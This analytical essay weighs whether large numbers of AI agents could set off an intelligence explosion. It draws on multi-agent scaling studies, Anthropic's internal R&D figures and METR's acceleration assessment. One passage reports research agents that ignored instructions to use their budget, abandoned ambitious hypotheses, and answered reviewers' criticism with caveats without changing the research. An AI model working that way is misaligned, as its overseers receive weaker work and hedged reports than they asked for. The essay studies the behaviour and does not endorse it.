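Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the usual picture of a singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primates' intelligence rose with the size of their social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate without each person rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people across generations. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

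They expect the next leap to follow the same pattern, with intelligence growing "like a city". Eight billion people would work alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents in shifting combinations. An agent facing a hard problem could split into copies, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Any copy could split again.

Primates don't support their claim well. They rely on the hypothesis that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, in which case individual brains improved too. Writing is a much better example, because people today have much the same brains as Sumerian scribes had five thousand years ago but can do far more. Better connections can therefore produce enormous gains without better minds, at least if the minds are as good as ours.

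But those gains took millennia. To fit five thousand years of comparable progress into ten, a society of machines would have to develop 500 times as fast as people did. Some of the delay came from obstacles that machines don't face. People copied books by hand, few could read them, and each generation spent its youth learning what the last one knew. A new copy of an AI model already has its training, and it can send a message to every other copy in seconds. Machines would still need time, as people did, to notice regularities in the world, invent concepts for them and test those concepts.

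Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's models can form new concepts. Current models learned concepts such as force from human writing. They think a model trained on as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, linking such models would spread and recombine existing concepts very quickly but would not add the kind of new ones that much of past progress depended on. They present this limit as a hypothesis, and they think a large collective could still far exceed human-level AI if it holds.

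Even if the historical argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the next leap in intelligence will come from many minds rather than one. People formed societies partly because they could not merge their brains. Machines might be able to merge, and Solomonoff's afterthought gives a reason to do it. A company with a thousand linked machines could perhaps turn them into one large mind, if that mind was more productive than the thousand. Evans and colleagues may be right that intelligence grows through connection, but that growth may lead to a single mind instead of a society.

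### Corporations, markets and one coordinator

Genewein and colleagues, who treat groups as a separate route to superintelligence, suggest that human-level systems might form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with their own goals and beliefs. A group could overcome the limits of any one member, such as its memory, by dividing a problem among specialists. They distinguish this division of labour from the build-up of knowledge over time. Even with every earlier physics text, they say, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive. When specialists save resources, a group can use the savings to add members and narrow their specialities, which may save still more, creating a feedback loop that doesn't require any individual to improve.

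Such a group can coordinate through markets or central control. In a market, prices and auctions can direct agents to useful work without anybody understanding the whole, as the auctions in *Economy of Minds* did on a small scale. With central control, human organisations need several layers of managers because a person can supervise only a few others. If each manager handles ten people, a million workers need six layers, and if managers pass on 90% of the important information at each layer, only 53% reaches the top. If each manager could handle a thousand people, two layers would be enough and 81% would reach the top. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee.

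Present models couldn't do that for a million employees by reading text. A coordinator with room for a million tokens could hold only one token from each. It would need helpers to read and summarise the rest, which would bring back some of the layers.

The benefits of specialisation are uncertain for groups made of copies, too. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a collective of identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, can become more intelligent than its members. They say that the specialists in today's groups are often the same model with a different prompt, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) supports their doubt. It replaced groups of agents with a single agent that chose from a library of skills. The single agent came close to the groups'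 performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. The method broke down when the library contained too many easily confused skills, but sorting them into a hierarchy helped. A single model can evidently play several specialists in turn, so the main advantage of several copies is that they can work at the same time.

### Human teams, and a model that argues with itself

The best-known evidence on group intelligence in people comes from a 2010 study in *Science*, which Evans and colleagues cite. Anita Woolley and four co-authors put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. This general ability correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members or that of the cleverest member. It was more closely related to how well members read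 other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

Later work disagrees about how much individual ability matters. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies of more than 5,000 people. They again found a general group ability, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill. This research mainly compares groups with other groups, so it can help explain why one team beats another, but it doesn't establish how far a team can exceed its best member.

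Something like a group discussion may also improve the reasoning of a single AI model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two models that write out long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built on the same foundations. They used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning on 8,262 problems. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view.

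To see whether this helps, they altered a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Strengthening an internal feature that is active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as in "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. They also trained two small models by rewarding correct answers and formatting, but not any style of reasoning. The models still developed conversational habits, and those first trained on written conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

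The doubling of accuracy is weaker evidence for a "society" than it may seem. Kim, Lai and colleagues chose the surprise feature from 32,768 candidates, and strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work much more often. The feature may just prompt the model to stop and look for mistakes, which a solitary thinker can also do. And if one model can hold both sides of a debate, some of the benefit of a group is available without more machines.

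### What groups of agents gain and lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small groups in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from 2025, and gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and total budget. In one kind of group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. The table shows how far each kind of group scored above or below the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

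| Task | Single agent's score | Agents working separately | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Agents that debated did better than a single agent at web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but much worse at planning. Across all tasks and types of group, the average change was −0.3%. The last two rows of the table are the least reliable, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

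The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation while a second reads company filings and a third studies a firm's operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent usually has to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object, in that order. The groups assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent their budget on messages about these three steps.

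Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, because a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. A score of 34.9% could almost triple, while one of 62.9% can grow by at most 59% of its value. Their statistical model, which included measures of task and organisation, explained only about 37% of the variation in results on data not used to fit it.

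The groups had the same total budget as the single agent, and the average trial used only 4,800 tokens, so each member of a group had less room to think. This is a fair test of whether splitting a mind into several helps, but the owner of a million machines would want to know what more machines can do with more computing.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to that question, because its groups used more tokens as they grew. Performance still rose at first and then fell. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as expected if every agent reads every other agent's messages. With eight agents, that means 56 message deliveries per round, and each agent has to find the useful parts of seven other lines of reasoning. These groups were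 tiny compared with those in the singularity debate, and a better organisation would not have every agent read everything. But the results don't support the idea that linking more copies automatically makes a group more intelligent.

### Why a thousand copies may be worth three

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent estimates some quantity, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the estimates of N agents then reduces random error as much as averaging

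N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. If ρ is 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones and a thousand are worth 3.3. A million are worth no more than that, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. Reducing ρ to 0.03 raises the limit to 33, so greater variety can help when greater numbers no longer do.

Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many effectively different ideas groups of agents produced. The total rose only from about 3.1 in groups of three to about 3.3 in groups of seven, because the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The added agents mostly repeated what the others had already suggested, even though the topics were not exhausted. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), agents with varied personas overlapped less and succeeded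 more often than agents with the same persona, although overlap still grew as groups got larger.

However, a more varied group can be less able. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on web research. Under a coordinator, the mixed groups scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups made only of the strong model. When the agents debated as equals, mixing raised the score by two points, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger model. The ideal group has members that are equally able but make different mistakes, which is hard to achieve by copying one model.

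Groups also fail when one agent builds on another's mistake. If a project passes through 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the project is right only 37% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of the errors before they spread raises this to 82%. If the checker is a copy of the agents it checks, with the same blind spots, and catches only 20% of the errors, the project is right only 45% of the time.

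In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, groups in which agents checked one another made 23% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while groups in which agents worked separately made about 5% more. They also report that separate agents amplify errors 17-fold, against about fourfold under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that failures of coordination cause. The groups failed at whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

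The most useful checks, such as running a program against a sound set of tests or verifying each step of a formal proof with software, don't depend on another model's judgement. With such a check, even copies of one model can do more as a group, because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and a thousand are almost certain to. But adding copies doesn't help if the problem requires an idea that the model would never produce.

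## What large numbers of AI agents have done for research so far

By August 2026, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at a time on research and engineering. AI companies like Anthropic now offer a partial test of the claim that enough machines could set off runaway progress even if none were better than a person. The test is partial because the agents are far better than people at some tasks, such as writing routine code quickly, and worse at others, such as judging whether a line of research is worth continuing. The agents also became more capable as their numbers grew, so it is hard to tell which change produced a given gain. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell these systems, and they keep many of the underlying records private.

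### Thirty thousand agents and the people they wait for

Anthropic published the figure of 30,000 in September, together with a new measure of AI's share in its work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds the problem, decides what to do about it and works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

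If the 26% share of the work that Claude leads measures time, and those tasks now take no time at all, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published on 16 October, found that agents' working hours overtook employees' hours in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These are hours of computing and tool use, and the Russian site iXBT points out in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that nobody has shown how much useful work the agents did in them.

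The same study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, though some of that may be sessions that people left open while they did something else. In a session with that much waiting, an infinitely fast agent would save at most a fifth of the time, whereas a person who always answered at once would save four fifths. More agents wouldn't shorten the waiting, because each would need answers from the same people. In some teams, reading everything the sessions produced could have taken more than half the working week. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22% of the sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

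Human attention is in short supply here, but better machines would need less of it. An agent that asked a quarter as many questions, and only the important ones, would reduce its supervisor's workload more than one that wrote faster.

### A million lines in eleven days

Large numbers of agents have done best on work that people can divide easily and a computer can check. The clearest example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude to do it. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to do it by hand. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, about 50 automated workflows did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

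The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps. Sumner split the job into four parts and set 16 copies of Claude to work on each. In about two days, they translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and each change went through two reviews for faults before it went in. The result did not yet compile into a working program, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

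At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate the million lines of new code would have taken about 13 hours. Most of the 11 days therefore went on other things, and writing the code faster would have saved little time. The project depended partly on Sumner. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Sumner says that on most of those days he read the agents' output for problems and had Claude change the workflow when he found one.

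We can roughly separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of each copy's speed. If the small team would have had five engineers, and 64 copies of Claude worked throughout the 11 days, there were 12.8 times as many workers. The project went 33 times as fast as it would have by hand, so each copy did about 2.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer would have. But the copies can work around the clock, while an engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so each copy may have done less per hour than an engineer. On these assumptions, most of the gain came from having more workers and from their longer hours.

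This was possible for two reasons. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, so nobody needed a new idea about what to build. Bun also had a test suite with a million assertions about how the program should behave, which applied equally to the Rust version. The result seems sound. Willison found 563 Rust file names inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which indicates that the new version was already in everyday use. Anthropic says in a guide to such projects that individual developers there used the same approach to move ten packages of code, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month.

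Agents have also produced new results in areas where software can check them. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They also mention a search of the Linux operating system in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws and drafted repairs for them. In AI research, agents have beaten expert humans at making small language models train faster, a task in which each attempt gets a score and only the best counts.

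### More code than people can check

Most software work has no test suite with a million assertions, so people have to read the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its head of technology set a target of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools. It reached the target, but only in the tenth month.

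| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. A study by He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group to account for other changes in the same months. Its main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. That figure is also uncertain because the developers chose when to start. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 45%.

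Machine labour grew much more than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Some of the extra money may have bought better code, but He and colleagues did not measure the code's value.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. AI tools took over part of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But this measure is coarse and would not detect a program slowly becoming harder to understand.

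Reviewers also seem to be in short supply outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. Pull requests from people who ran fleets of agents got the least review, and another person reviewed fewer than 30% of them. Human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

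Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, this gap would arise if coding was originally about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it with users and persuading a company to ship it. Some of these tasks require judgement, and others involve waiting for customers or managers, however good the machines are.

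People also needed time to learn how to use the agents. After three months with AI, developers at the company He and colleagues studied produced about 1.5 times as much as before, and after nine months about twice as much. The models improved over the same period, so He and colleagues could not tell how much of the later gain came from the developers' experience. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain was 12%, which could have been due to chance. An organisation with old systems may therefore gain less from many agents than a new organisation gains from far fewer.

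### Two rejected papers

AI research involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and noticing when an approach has failed, as well as writing and checking code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One of the researchers behind each original paper then marked the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not public at the time.

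Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further credit for experiments. It could also delegate tasks to other agents. The agents did all the engineering, read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

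One agent studied how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring methods for its question but settled on one after five hours.

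These agents were not held back by their number or speed. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it, so they could have started more agents or run more experiments. An agent that gives up on a good idea after one small test would still give up, only sooner, if it ran 50 times faster.

The reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, so the agents could think of reasonable ideas. However, they tested the ideas badly and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. They seem to have recognized these faults but given them too little weight.

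Large numbers of agents might still help if AI reviewers can recognise good research. A company could then have agents write ten thousand papers and keep the few that pass review. It could also train agents on the reviewers' judgements. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether this would work. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted either paper, but both were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good one.

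Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is evidence against counting such models as human-equivalent researchers, although a model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee a great deal of time.

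### Two years of progress in one

A company's research could speed up even if its agents never wrote a good paper unaided, because its researchers supply the judgement and the agents do the rest. The best evidence on what researchers and agents achieve together is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining data on unreleased models and interviewing researchers, and took no payment.

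Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on an index combining many tests of AI ability have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, in which case AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

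This effect is large, but much smaller than the growth in activity. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. With six agent hours for every human hour, total working time is seven times the human time alone. If an agent hour were worth as much as a human hour and λ were 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, research would go 4.3 times as fast.

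The speedup of only 1.7 times has at least two possible explanations. Either λ is about 0.27, so extra workers add very little, or λ is 0.75 and an hour of an agent's work is worth about ten minutes of a person's. The first would weaken the case that large numbers of agents are enough. The second would mean that the agents are limited by the quality of their work, which could change with the next model. A shortage of computing power for experiments could produce the same figures. The hours also cover the whole company, not just its researchers, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

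Employees' estimates do not help choose between these explanations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

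Even an accurate poll would not show how much faster the company is progressing. After an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that staff would have to be roughly 40 times as productive for progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and offers a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's.

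METR's own result has several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included. The index may exaggerate progress in general ability because it covers well-specified tasks with easily verified answers, at which agents do best. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

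Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be true, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

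Public information alone shows much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

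Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI is already speeding up the development of AI. Anthropic wrote in September that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

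METR's findings support the claim that AI is speeding up AI development, but that is weaker than the claim that the feedback can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to do so, though it is getting stronger. Both can be true. If each improvement in AI brings another only half as large, like the shrinking gains that worried Chalmers, then AI is improving AI, but the process dies out unless people keep adding money, chips and ideas of their own, as they still do in 2026.

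Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report released with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR published its figures six weeks later, and the part that METR attributes to AI also falls short of a doubling, so the figures don't necessarily contradict the card. However, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

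According to METR, people still make the most important contributions to training new models, and AI mainly assists them. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, and no evidence of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months. But Infobae notes that METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that METR is not confident in this conclusion.

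One year at twice the old pace isn't enough to tell whether the loop will explode or fade, since both kinds of growth can look alike early on. A second doubling, with spending, staff and computing power growing no faster than before, would be stronger evidence of an explosion. If the pace instead stays at about twice its old level, the agents will have raised the growth rate once, as in Hanson's model, without making it keep rising.
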